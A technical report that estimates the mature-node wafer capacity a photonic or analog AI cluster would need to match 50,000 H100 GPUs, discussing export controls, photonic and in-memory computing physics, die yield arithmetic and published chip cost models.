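# Mature-node wafer capacity needed to build a frontier-scale photonic or analog AI cluster

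## Why older chip factories might matter for AI computing

Photonic and analog AI chips do the main arithmetic of a neural network with light or electric currents instead of digital logic. Companies and university groups in China and the United States have built working examples, but nobody yet runs them at the scale of a large AI data centre. Part of the interest in them is political, because the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them since 2022. China has many older production lines that can make the key parts of a photonic or analog chip, so some Chinese economists and executives see these chips as a way around the controls.

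### Wafers and process nodes

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 200 or 300 mm across. A factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. It projects a pattern onto the surface with light (lithography), etches or deposits material to follow the pattern, and repeats the cycle for weeks or months. It then saws the wafer into rectangular chips, or dies. A larger die takes up more of the wafer and is more likely to contain a defect, so doubling a die's area more than halves the number of working chips per wafer.

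A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, such as 90 nm, 28 nm or 7 nm. The number once matched a physical dimension of the transistor, the switch engineers use to build digital logic. It is now mostly a marketing label, but a smaller number still means more transistors per square millimetre and less energy each time one switches. Mature nodes are those at 28 nm or older, and their transistors are mostly flat. At about 16 or 14 nm, manufacturers moved to the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the wafer like a fin. The gate controls this channel from three sides, so less current leaks through.

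Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography only at around 7 nm and below. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and China cannot import them. *Controlling Light*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says the US-led controls go further and aim to deny China the equipment for logic chips below 16–14 nm. A 28 nm fab does not need EUV and is outside the range these controls target.

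### What a GPU gains from a fine node and fast memory

Finer transistors let a chip of a given size do more computing, as two generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs show. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the A100 of 2020 as a 7 nm chip of 826 mm² that performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts. The H100 of 2022, made on a finer process that Nvidia calls 4N, has a die of 814 mm² and performs about 990 trillion on 700 watts. That is about three times the throughput from slightly less silicon, and about 1.8 times the throughput per watt. Some of the gain came from better circuit design, but the finer process made room for the new circuits. Nvidia could not have made the A100 much larger, because a standard lithography machine exposes only about 858 mm² at once.

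Arithmetic is only half of what the chip has to do. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor must read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, out of memory. Engineers estimate the effect with a simple bound:

attainable throughput = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

Here *P* is the chip's peak throughput, *B* is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and *I* is the number of operations it performs on each byte it reads. The H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 295 operations per byte to reach its peak throughput. When it serves one user with 16-bit weights, it reads two bytes per weight and does one multiplication and one addition, so *I* is roughly 1 and the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak. Serving many users together raises *I* because the chip uses each weight for more operations per read,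 but it must also repeatedly read a separate store of intermediate results for each conversation.

This is why leading GPUs carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. The H100 has 80 GB of it. Patel and Singh report that HBM has been in short supply since 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. A chip that multiplies faster would not by itself relieve the shortage.

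### Multiplying a matrix with light

The operation that dominates a neural network is multiplying a matrix of weights *w* by a list of inputs *x*. Each output is a sum of products:

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Multiplying a vector of 64 inputs by a matrix to get 64 outputs takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. CSIS puts this kind of work at over 90 per cent of the operations a neural network performs when in use. A digital chip needs a block of transistors for every multiplier, so its designers always want smaller transistors.

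A photonic tensor core multiplies numbers using light. A laser supplies a steady beam, and a modulator, a device that varies light in response to a voltage, sets the beam's brightness to the input *x*ⱼ. A second modulator lets through a fraction equal to the weight *w*ᵢⱼ, so the light that emerges is proportional to their product. A detector converts this light into electric charge, and the charge from successive pulses adds up to the sum of the products. The design in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* has little more than these parts (one laser, two modulators and a charge-collecting receiver) and reaches 120 billion operations a second. Bigger chips spread the light over a grid of weights and compute the products in parallel. Many use interferometers, which split a beam in two, delay one half slightly and recombine them, so that the waves reinforce or cancel by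 an amount that depends on the weight.

These optical parts don't get better by becoming very small, because the wavelength of the light, between 1 and 2 micrometres, sets their size. *Roadmapping the Next Generation of Silicon Photonics* (Shekhar, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2023) explains that a silicon waveguide, the channel that carries the light, cannot shrink much below its present width of 400 to 500 nm, and that the gaps between waveguides must be wider still to stop light leaking across. A 3 nm production line would make much the same waveguide as a 90 nm line, at a far higher price. Lightmatter, an American company, reportedly makes its photonic parts on a 90 nm process, and the Chinese foundry SMIC reportedly made a part-optical vision chip for Tsinghua University at 180 nm.

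The optics, however, depend on electronics. Data arrive as digital numbers, so the chip needs converters to turn them into analog signals and back again. It also needs circuits that hold every optical element steady when the temperature changes. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) begins its performance estimate with the power and area of these converters. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes the company's processor, which has about 1 million photonic components and 50 billion transistors, or about 50,000 transistors for each photonic component.

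It is still unclear how small those transistors must be. In *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) compare Lightmatter's machine with PACE, a 64 × 64 processor from their own company, Lightelligence of Shanghai. PACE's control chip is made at 28 nm, a mature node, but its published results concern a class of optimisation problems. Lightmatter's processor ran standard neural networks, including the language model BERT, but its control logic is made at 12 nm, a FinFET node. The better evidence that photonic processors can run AI models therefore comes from a machine that a mature-node fab could not make in full.

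### Multiplying a matrix inside a memory

Analog in-memory computing uses a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance *G*, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages *V* along the rows. By Ohm's law each cell passes a current equal to *G* × *V*, and the currents that meet on a column add up of their own accord:

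*I*ᵢ = Σⱼ *G*ᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ

A converter at the bottom of the column reads the result. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* notes that IBM has built a 64-core chip of this kind that runs deep networks. The design is attractive because the weights stay in place, which addresses the memory problem that limits GPUs. But every weight needs at least one cell of its own, so a model with 70 billion weights needs at least 70 billion cells, unless the chip keeps rewriting them and loses much of the advantage.

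The cells do not need the smallest transistors because they have to hold a finely graded value for a long time rather than switch fast. Flash cells also need programming voltages of around 10 volts, which very small transistors cannot withstand. Shrinking a cell also tends to make neighbouring cells less alike, which directly adds error to the sum. As with photonics, the converters and the digital logic would still benefit from a finer node.

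In November 2026 the Chinese company Anatrix unveiled the AX100, an analog chip that it says fabs can make with mature processes, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). The AX100 solves matrix equations, meaning that it finds the unknown inputs that would produce a given output. This is useful in robotics, wireless networks and some steps of training, but it differs from the bulk multiplication that GPUs spend most of their time on.

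### The argument for a mature-node route

The argument is that export controls work because leading AI chips need very fine transistors, and China cannot buy the machines that print them. If most AI work is matrix multiplication, and coarse devices can do it using light or electric current, then a country with plenty of older fabs can get the computing power without those machines. Shen Yichen, the founder of Lightelligence, said at a conference in 2020 that with photonics, 28 nm electronic chips could "produce the effect of 7 nm electronic chips".

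CSIS found the same idea among Chinese policy thinkers. Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank in Beijing, said in March 2023 that photonic chips could let China "change lanes and overtake", and put their speed and capacity at more than 1,000 times those of existing chips. Yao Yang, then a dean at Peking University, expected them to make electronic chips obsolete. Sui Jun, president of the Beijing firm SinTone, made the narrower point that producing photonic chips does not require EUV. *Illuminating the Future*, from the Washington research group Jamestown Foundation, also records Sui's point, and adds that Xi Jinping said in 2022 that China could achieve breakthroughs ahead of others in the photonic-electronic industry. The Berlin institute MERICS accepts the manufacturing premise. Its *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips* notes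 that these chips use larger nodes and that the older machinery for making them is plentiful in China.

These statements are not equally reliable. The point about EUV is well founded, at least for the optical parts. Chen gives a factor of 1,000 without naming a chip or workload, so nobody can check it. Xi was speaking of an industry that also makes lasers and telecoms equipment. Shen and Sui both run companies that stand to gain. Jin Xianmin, a committed advocate who directs a photonic chip institute in Wuxi and heads a company in the field, said in ICviews' *Photonic Chips* (2025) that the lack of EUV does not hold photonics back. But he conceded that his production line's workarounds had lowered its yield, the share of chips that work, and he expects computing to use both light and electronics.

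Much of this discussion also confuses computing with light and communicating with it. Optical links, which are already sold commercially, carry data between electronic processors faster than copper does. They can make a cluster of mediocre chips more useful, but the electronic chips still do the arithmetic. In July 2026 Shen predicted that silicon photonic chips would grow from under 3 per cent of the chips in computing centres to over 30 per cent within five years, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *'Shanghai takes the lead'* (2026). The large deployment Shen pointed to is a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Lightmatter presents its photonic processor as a look ahead and says that its present business is connecting chips. Sales figures for photonics are therefore weak evidence of whether it can replace a GPU. Cao (2026) reported in *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass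 US controls* that the start-up Dongfang Suanxin is betting on another workaround, stacking chips vertically.

### The Shanghai laboratory and its director's caution

In June 2026 the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with Lightelligence as its industrial partner. *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) presented the lab as part of China's effort to get past power constraints and US technology curbs. Its researchers are to work on chip architectures, optical components, the integration of photonics with silicon, and the algorithms to run on these systems. The director, Zou Weiwen, called optical computing an important pathway to breakthroughs in computing power.

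Zou also said that the field faces "fundamental scientific challenges" and lacks mature software and algorithms that can use the hardware well, according to The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026). Zou has an incentive to sound confident, which makes this admission more credible. Liu and colleagues, who work at Lightelligence, give a similar account in more detail. Photonic computing is analog and therefore sensitive to noise, while AI software assumes exact digital numbers. Optical loss, manufacturing yield and packaging also make larger systems harder to build.

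Precision is probably the hardest of these problems because physics determines how much light it requires. Where the random arrival of photons is the main source of noise, each extra bit of precision takes about four times as much light. The industry's move towards 4-bit arithmetic makes this problem easier, and Lightmatter is relying on that shift. Still, Patel and Singh concluded in August 2026 that photonic computing was not ready for production at frontier scale.

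### A question of quantity

Even if researchers solve these problems and an older fab can make a working photonic or analog chip, export controls might still be effective, because a cluster needs many such chips. Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second and the H100 performs 990 trillion, so it would take about fifteen of the Lightmatter processors to match one GPU on paper. Optical parts are also large, which makes the dies larger, so fewer fit on each wafer. A fab that makes car or appliance chips at 28 nm cannot necessarily make germanium light detectors or analog memory cells, so a country's total mature-node capacity may be a poor guide to how much of it could be used for these chips.

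The benchmark is a cluster of 50,000 Nvidia H100 SXM GPUs, with a combined peak of about 49.5 million trillion 16-bit operations a second and 4 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. How many wafers a month would a photonic or analog cluster of equal throughput need, and from which kinds of production line? How much memory, advanced logic, laser light and electricity would it need? Could China supply all of that from lines it already has or can build, without the parts it cannot buy under the export rules?

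## How to convert a GPU cluster into wafer starts

### What the benchmark cluster can do

An estimate of wafers has to start from a fixed amount of computing. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 SXM at 1,979 trillion operations a second (TOPS) with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 TOPS with 8-bit numbers. Both figures assume sparsity, a feature that skips half of a model's weights when developers have set them to zero in a regular pattern. An ordinary dense model gets half as much, 989 TOPS at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. Nvidia's announcement of the chip (2022) gives preliminary dense and sparse figures side by side, which also differ by a factor of two. Using the sparse figure for a dense model therefore doubles the estimated size of the cluster.

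The benchmark cluster's dense totals are 49.5 million TOPS at 16 bits and 99 million TOPS at 8 bits. These totals count one multiply-accumulate, a multiplication followed by an addition, as two operations. Some hardware papers count it as one, so their figures need doubling before comparison.

Each H100 die measures 814 mm², so the cluster contains about 41 square metres of processor silicon. The chip's compute density, which is its throughput divided by its area, is 1.2 TOPS/mm² at 16 bits and 2.4 TOPS/mm² at 8 bits. A rival chip with a hundredth of that density would need a hundred times as much silicon to match the cluster's throughput.

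By late 2026 the benchmark cluster is small by American standards. The research group Epoch AI measures data centres in H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and projected that Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene would each reach about 1 million by November 2026. The benchmark cluster is about a twentieth the size of each of these. These figures are totals for whole sites, and Epoch AI cautions that the buildings on a site may not share a network.

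The benchmark is closer in size to Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, so the benchmark would be about 60% of its size. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, from the newsletter techbuzzchina, examines the Chinese delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. The claim suggests that a cluster of roughly this size is useful, although those chips were not H100s.

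The estimates scale linearly, so matching Colossus 2 would take 22 times as many chips and wafers as matching the benchmark.

### From throughput to wafers

The conversion takes four steps. The first gives the number of chips:

chips needed = *T* / (*t* × *u*)

*T* is the throughput of the benchmark cluster and *t* is the peak throughput of one replacement chip. The relative compute utilisation, *u*, is the fraction of its peak throughput that the replacement chip reaches on a real workload, divided by the fraction that an H100 reaches on the same workload. If an H100 ran at 40% of its peak and a photonic chip at 20%, *u* would be 0.5 and the cluster would need twice as many photonic chips as their peak ratings suggest.

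The next step is to find how many dies fit on a wafer of diameter *d* when each has area *S*:

gross dies per wafer = π*d*²/4*S* − π*d*/√(2*S*)

Dividing wafer area by die area gives too many dies, because rectangles do not fill a circle. The subtraction removes the incomplete dies around the edge, and it matters most for large dies on small wafers. A 300 mm wafer holds 63 dies of 814 mm², but a 200 mm wafer holds only 23, a ratio of 2.7. The usual conversion factor is 2.25, the ratio of the wafers' areas, so using it to convert a 200 mm line's capacity into 300 mm wafers somewhat overstates how many large dies the line can make.

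Some of these dies will not work. If defects land at random with an average density *D*, the chance that a die has none is:

yield = e^(−*DS*)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 100 mm² has a yield of 90% and a die of 814 mm² has a yield of 44%. Real defects tend to cluster, so the actual yield of large dies is higher than this calculation gives. Designers can also include spare circuits. The full H100 die has 144 processing blocks and the SXM product uses 132, so Nvidia can sell many faulty dies.

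The last step spreads the wafers over the time available:

wafer starts per month = good dies needed / (gross dies per wafer × yield × months)

The build time here is always 12 months. A longer build would need fewer wafer starts per month, but the cluster would be further behind the largest site by the time it was ready. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site doubles every seven months, so it more than triples in a year. The 12 months cover only wafer starts. The fab then needs weeks to finish the last wafers, and Epoch AI assumes about ten more weeks between a finished logic wafer and a shipped accelerator.

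### The GPU baseline

The H100 die has an area of 814 mm², and dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by that gives 87. The edge correction removes 23, which leaves about 63 gross dies per wafer. The cluster therefore needs about 800 wafers if every die works. At a yield of 70% it needs about 1,130, or 95 wafer starts a month for a year.

The 70% die yield is an assumption, since neither Nvidia nor its manufacturer TSMC publishes the figure. Epoch AI uses a range of 50–85% for chips at advanced nodes, with large dies near the low end. That range would put the total between about 930 and 1,590 wafers. Epoch AI's method is nearly the same as the one above, with two refinements. It leaves out a 3 mm ring at the edge of the wafer, which reduces the gross dies from 63 to 60. It also divides by the packaging yield (95–99% for the H100's type of packaging), because a failure when the processor and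 its memory are joined wastes a good die. Together these refinements add less than 11% to the total, well within the uncertainty about die yield.

Epoch AI's estimates of world output at 5 nm, the family that includes the H100's process, add up to about 2.4 million wafers in 2025. At that rate, fabs finish the roughly 1,100 wafers needed for the whole benchmark cluster in about four hours. The four largest American designers of AI chips together used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity that year, but took about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value. The number of logic wafers has therefore not been the main limit on GPU supply. Even if a photonic or analog cluster needed a hundred times as many wafers as the GPU cluster, it would need only about 9,500 a month.

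### Choices that move the answer

Precision is the easiest choice to get wrong. An H100's throughput halves when it goes from 8 bits to 16, a fairly modest penalty compared with the extra power an analog chip would need. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) models a converter's power as proportional to 2^*b* × *f*, where *b* is the number of bits and *f* the number of samples per second. Going from 8 bits to 16 at the same speed would therefore multiply that power by 256. For this reason, a photonic or analog chip rated at 8 bits should be compared with the 8-bit target of 99 million TOPS. Using the H100's 16-bit figure would halve the apparent number of wafers needed.

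Peak throughput is a poor guide to usable throughput, and probably a worse one for new chips than for GPUs. In their review, Zhu and colleagues plotted published photonic prototypes against Nvidia GPUs by compute density and energy efficiency. Some photonic designs came out ahead, but the points were spread over orders of magnitude. They attribute most of this spread to differences in workload, precision, assumed utilisation, and whether the designers had counted lasers, converters and control circuits. They conclude that figures for the optical core alone do not translate directly into system performance. A wafer estimate therefore needs sustained throughput per unit area of all the silicon, including the electronics.

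The conversion also depends on what the cluster is for. Training changes the weights repeatedly, which suits a chip with fast modulators better than one with memory cells that are slow to write. A cluster that only runs finished models can leave the weights fixed, but its work has two phases. Patel and Singh explain that arithmetic limits how fast the chip reads a prompt (prefill), because it processes all the tokens together. Memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes the answer (decode), as in the earlier example of an H100 serving one user. For decode, it would make more sense to match the benchmark's combined memory bandwidth, about 168,000 trillion bytes a second, than its TOPS.

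Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, meaning running models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index of inference performance accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. An estimate based on TOPS alone therefore overstates the inference performance of a chip that multiplies quickly but has little memory bandwidth.

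Storage can matter more than speed for analog in-memory computing, because the weights have to fit in the processors themselves:

chips needed for storage = weights × copies × cells per weight / cells per chip

The cluster needs the larger of this number and the number from throughput. If a chip had 100 million cells and used one per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need 10,000 chips to hold one copy, however fast each chip was. GPU clusters rarely have this problem. Patel and Singh put the weights of LLaMA-3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, at 140 GB, so the benchmark's memory could hold over 28,000 copies if it held nothing else.

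Starting from the GPU baseline, the table shows the effect of a twofold error in each of these choices and in two others that affect the wafer count.

| Choice | Twofold error | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 95 |
| Bit precision | The rating used for the chip was for half as many bits | 190 |
| Peak or usable throughput | The chip obtains half the expected share of its peak | 190 |
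| Training or inference | Bandwidth sets the pace and is half what the estimate assumed | 190 |
| Throughput or storage | Holding the weights takes twice as many chips as the arithmetic | 190 |
| Die area | The die is half as large for the same throughput | 36 |
| Build time | Six months instead of 12 | 190 |

The number of wafers rises more than proportionally with die area because larger dies waste more of the wafer's edge and have a lower yield. Each of the other errors doubles the answer, and errors in the same direction multiply, so four of them would raise the baseline from 95 wafers a month to about 1,500. That is still trivial for the GPU industry, but the same factor of 16 could determine whether the few production lines that can make a photonic cluster have enough capacity for it.

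### An earlier estimate for digital chips

In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar estimate for ordinary digital chips. They estimated the cost of making and running an AI chip at an older node. Their estimate is relevant here because a country that cannot buy the newest chips could also make more digital chips on its older lines, without any photonics.

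Khan and Mann's model starts with TSMC's investment in its large fabs per wafer of annual capacity. They fitted a trend to these investments over time and used each node's introduction date to read off its value. They then estimated how much of that capital each wafer used up in 2020. Depreciation was about a quarter of TSMC's revenue from 2004 to 2018, so they set the wafer price at about four times that amount. They divided the wafer price by the number of chips per wafer to get the chip price. A TechSpot article, *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, reproduces the results for the newer nodes. The last column below is the ratio of the two prices.

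| Node | Price per wafer | Price per chip | Implied chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

The model compares chips with equal numbers of transistors, and coarser transistors take up more room, so a 16/12 nm line would need about six times as many wafers as a 5 nm line. That brings the benchmark to roughly 6,700 wafers, or 560 a month, before allowing for slower transistors. The older chip costs only about 40% more to buy.

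The larger penalty is electricity. CSET concluded that, including running costs, older AI chips bring overall costs and slowdowns at least ten times greater than the best chips do.

Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, objected that CSET's model applies the same cost ratios to every node and writes off about 25% of the capital each year, whereas TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten. TSMC's 90 nm equipment was fully depreciated by 2020. Jones concluded that CSET's prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by a factor of ten. He sells competing cost models, but he checked his own against TSMC's published accounts. If he is right, newer nodes are cheaper relative to older ones than CSET estimated, which strengthens its conclusion.

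Some of the inputs have since changed. Epoch AI's central estimate for a 5 nm wafer in 2024 and 2025 is $17,500, close to the price that looked too high in 2020. Bajarin (2026) argues in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that the cost per transistor had flattened by TSMC's 3 nm generation and now rises at its newest nodes, N2 and A16. The logic chip has also become a smaller share of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for about 13% of what the four largest American designers spent on AI chip components in 2025, while high-bandwidth memory accounted for 60%.

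CSET compared old chips with the best ones on the market, and a buyer with access to both would still choose the best. The biggest change is that Chinese buyers have often lacked that choice since the 2022 export controls. A photonic or analog chip could be far worse than an H100 and still be useful to them if it outperformed a digital chip from the same older fab.

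## Wafers needed for a photonic cluster

Lightmatter's processor is the best starting point for a wafer estimate because the company has run ordinary neural networks on it and published its throughput and die size. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) describes four tensor cores, each a 128 × 128 grid of multiplying units on a 14 × 24.96 mm die. Together, the cores perform 65.5 TOPS at 16 bits.

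### One processor scaled up to the benchmark

An H100 performs 989 TOPS at 16 bits. If both chips obtain the same share of their peak on real work, the first steps are:

989 / 65.5 = 15.1 processors per H100

15.1 × 50,000 = 755,000 processors

755,000 × 4 = 3.02 million tensor-core dies

Each die has an area of 349 mm², so a 300 mm wafer has the area of 202 dies. The edge correction removes 36, which leaves about 166 gross dies per wafer. The cluster therefore needs about 18,000 wafers if every die works.

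An assumed yield of 50%, which corresponds to about 0.2 defects per square centimetre, doubles the total to 36,000 wafers, or 3,000 wafer starts a month for a year. At half that defect density, the yield would be 70% and the cluster would need about 2,100 starts a month. The yield could also be lower than 50%, because small errors in the width of a waveguide can spoil an optical die that has no defect in the usual sense. Lightmatter says it had to use dedicated circuits to stabilise each of the processor's roughly one million optical elements. The estimate also assumes that the company can test each die before packaging. If the dies were untested, only one package in sixteen would contain four good ones.

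Many older lines use 200 mm wafers, which hold only 66 of these dies. Building the cluster on such a line would take about 46,000 wafers before yield loss and 91,000 after accounting for it, or 7,600 a month over a year.

These totals cover only the tensor cores. Each package also holds two control chips, which need separate wafers from a 12 nm FinFET line. The tensor cores are reportedly made at 90 nm, but this is less certain, because Lightmatter's article on the processor does not name the process and Liu and colleagues give a node only for the control logic. The node affects which fabs could make the tensor cores, but not the wafer count, which depends on die area. The tensor cores reportedly contain analog circuits as well as optics, so the fab would have to make transistors and waveguides on the same wafer.

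The "16-bit" label also needs qualification, because Lightmatter's number format groups values into blocks that each share one scale factor, set by the block's largest value. The processor rounds the scaled values to a fixed number of steps, multiplies them in analog and then restores the scale. It also amplifies the analog result before a converter reads it to preserve small differences, although this may make the largest values overflow. The method works well on some networks. Liu and colleagues report that the processor kept 97.8% of full 32-bit accuracy on a standard image-recognition test, without retraining.

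But a network that tolerates this treatment may also run at 8 bits on an H100, so the H100's 8-bit rate of 1,979 TOPS is the better comparison for Lightmatter's 65.5 TOPS. Using that rate would double all the wafer counts above, and the cluster would need about 6,000 wafer starts a month.

### Why the dies do so little for their size

The four tensor cores have a combined area of 1,398 mm², so their compute density is 0.047 TOPS/mm². The H100's is 1.2, about 26 times as high. The photonic equivalent of the benchmark cluster would contain about 1,055 square metres of processor silicon instead of 41.

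The density of a grid of multiplying units depends on three quantities:

compute density = 2 × *f* × *n* / *a*

*f* is the number of new inputs a unit receives per second, *n* is the number of wavelengths that carry separate data through it at once, and *a* is the area of one unit, including its share of the surrounding circuits. The factor of 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition are counted as two operations.

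Lightmatter's grid has 16,384 units on each die, so *a* is about 0.021 mm², a square 146 micrometres on a side. If each unit handles one stream of data, a total of 65.5 TOPS implies that *f* is 500 million a second. An optical modulator can run tens of times faster. With the same dies and one wavelength, Lightmatter would need about 13 billion inputs a second to match the H100's density.

Zhu and colleagues call component density the wrong measure of photonic hardware. They put modern transistor density at about 10 billion per square centimetre. Lightmatter's dies have roughly 70,000 optical components in the same area, but the gap in throughput is only 26-fold because each optical component contributes far more operations than a transistor. In principle, designers could close the remaining gap with faster signals, more wavelengths or smaller units.

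Dumé reports that Lightmatter's team believes the architecture could grow to 512 × 512 units on a single die. At the present speed, such a die would perform 262 TOPS, and the cluster would need only about 530 wafer starts a month. However, the 858 mm² exposure limit leaves only 0.0033 mm² for each unit, less than a sixth of the present size, so the plan depends on a smaller unit design that Lightmatter has yet to demonstrate.

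### What PACE's speed-ups measure

Lightelligence's PACE has a 64 × 64 grid and about 16,000 optical components. Dumé reports that it solves a certain type of problem 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. If each PACE chip were therefore counted as 500 GPUs, 100 chips would replace the whole benchmark cluster.

The chip passes 64 inputs, each either light or dark, through the grid of weights. Electronics then compare each of the 64 sums with a programmable threshold and feed the resulting ones and zeros back into the grid. This loop repeats until the values settle. It suits problems such as max-cut, where the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Physicists write such problems as an Ising model, a set of magnets that each point up or down.

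One pass through the grid takes 8,192 operations. An H100 at its peak rate would need about 8 picoseconds for that, compared with 3 nanoseconds for PACE. In practice a GPU takes microseconds, because it has to start each small step separately and wait for the previous result. PACE is faster here because its delay between steps is short, while the GPU is almost idle. The delay matters much less when training a language model or serving it to many users, because the GPU then has very large batches of independent work. The headline time of five nanoseconds is long enough for only one or two passes, so it probably describes a single step or a very easy problem.

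*Metadevices that compute* (2026) lists PACE at 8.19 TOPS, which is what a 64 × 64 grid delivers if it receives a new input every nanosecond. At that rate, meeting the benchmark's 8-bit target would take about 12 million chips. This is an underestimate, because PACE's inputs have one bit each, so an 8-bit input would need eight passes, followed by digital circuits to add up the results. A loop in which each pass waits for the previous one would also reach only about a third of 8.19 TOPS. Liu and colleagues put PACE's average accuracy at 7.61 bits, but *Metadevices that compute* notes that this does not make it equivalent to an 8-bit GPU, and that ratios between such differently measured figures do not show an advantage in real applications.

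A larger version, PACE 2, followed in 2025. *歷史、發展及公司架構*, the company-history chapter of Lightelligence's draft Hong Kong listing document, describes it as a 128 × 128 chip with over 40,000 optical components and calls it the first use of the company's technology on complex commercial models. The chapter's entry on PACE 2 doesn't give a clock rate or die area. If PACE 2 runs at the same rate as PACE, it performs about 33 TOPS, half as much as Lightmatter's four-core processor. It has about 2.4 optical components per multiplying unit, compared with 15 for Lightmatter's, so its dies may be smaller for the same work. Without the die area, nobody outside the company can estimate how many wafers it would require.

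### Designs that can run a transformer

A cluster for language models has to run transformers, which rules out some photonic designs. A transformer works out how much each token should draw on the others, a step called attention. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of numbers, and combines them:

attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the matrices of queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. In an ordinary layer, one of the two matrices being multiplied holds trained weights that stay the same for every user. In *QK*ᵀ both matrices depend on the text, so the chip has to load both while it runs.

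Zhu and colleagues divided photonic tensor cores into three families and simulated one design from each: a mesh of interferometers, a bank of microrings and a crossbar. Every design had 8 × 8 cores, 12 wavelengths, 8-bit precision and a rate of 5 billion inputs a second. The simulation included the converters, memory and lasers as well as the optics. The two tasks had the same number of multiplications, about 2.1 million. One compared four queries with 1,024 keys, and the other passed a batch of four inputs through a layer with fixed weights.

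An interferometer mesh cannot do the attention task at a useful speed. Its weights are not stored individually, so a computer must first break the whole matrix down into a sequence of rotations and scalings, then set every interferometer to match. Zhu and colleagues report that this calculation takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for a 12 × 12 matrix. A chip running at 5 billion inputs a second could do 7.5 million steps in that time. The optical elements then take between 10 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds to change. Attention requires a new matrix for every token, so the mesh would be idle nearly all the time, and Zhu and colleagues left it out of their attention test.

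A mesh could handle the fixed layers and leave attention to a digital chip, but even this is awkward for large models. The cluster's 3.02 million Lightmatter dies have 49.5 billion multiplying units in total, too few to hold a model with a trillion weights, so the chips would have to keep swapping weights. If a swap takes 10 microseconds, a mesh that handles 5 billion inputs a second has to process 50,000 inputs with each set of weights to spend half its time computing. Lightmatter's processor avoids this delay because it applies the weights electrically, at the detectors, and can change them without retuning the optics.

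Microrings, tiny loops of waveguide that each respond to one wavelength, take up much less room. But they represent numbers as brightness, which cannot be negative. To multiply two numbers that may each be negative, the chip has to split both into positive and negative parts and compute up to four products, which takes two to four times as much hardware. Some designs store the weights in phase-change material instead, but this wears out. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir, 2026) gives its lifetime as 1 million to 100 million writes. At one write every 10 microseconds, even 100 million writes would be used up in 17 minutes.

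The crossbar did best. Fast modulators feed both matrices into the grid, one along the rows and the other along the columns, so nothing has to settle before the next numbers arrive. A detector at each crossing multiplies the two signals and adds up the results over time. The design also saves area, because each modulator serves a whole row or column. Doubling the number of rows and columns quadruples the number of multiplications but only doubles the modulators and converters.

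At the simulated settings, eight cores with 512 crossings in total would reach about 61 TOPS. Lightmatter needs 65,536 units for about the same throughput because it runs at a tenth of the speed and, on the assumption above, uses one wavelength instead of 12. Zhu and colleagues find that the crossbar competes with Nvidia's A100 when density and energy efficiency are considered together. The A100 delivers about 0.76 TOPS/mm² at 8 bits. A photonic cluster with the same density would need 131 square metres of silicon to meet the 8-bit target. With dies the size of Lightmatter's and a 50% yield, that would require about 375 wafer starts a month.

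This result comes from a model, and its tasks are tiny. At full speed, the crossbar would finish the attention task in about 70 nanoseconds. Unless the keys were already on the chip, memory would have to deliver them at 7.7 terabytes a second to keep up, more than twice the H100's memory bandwidth.

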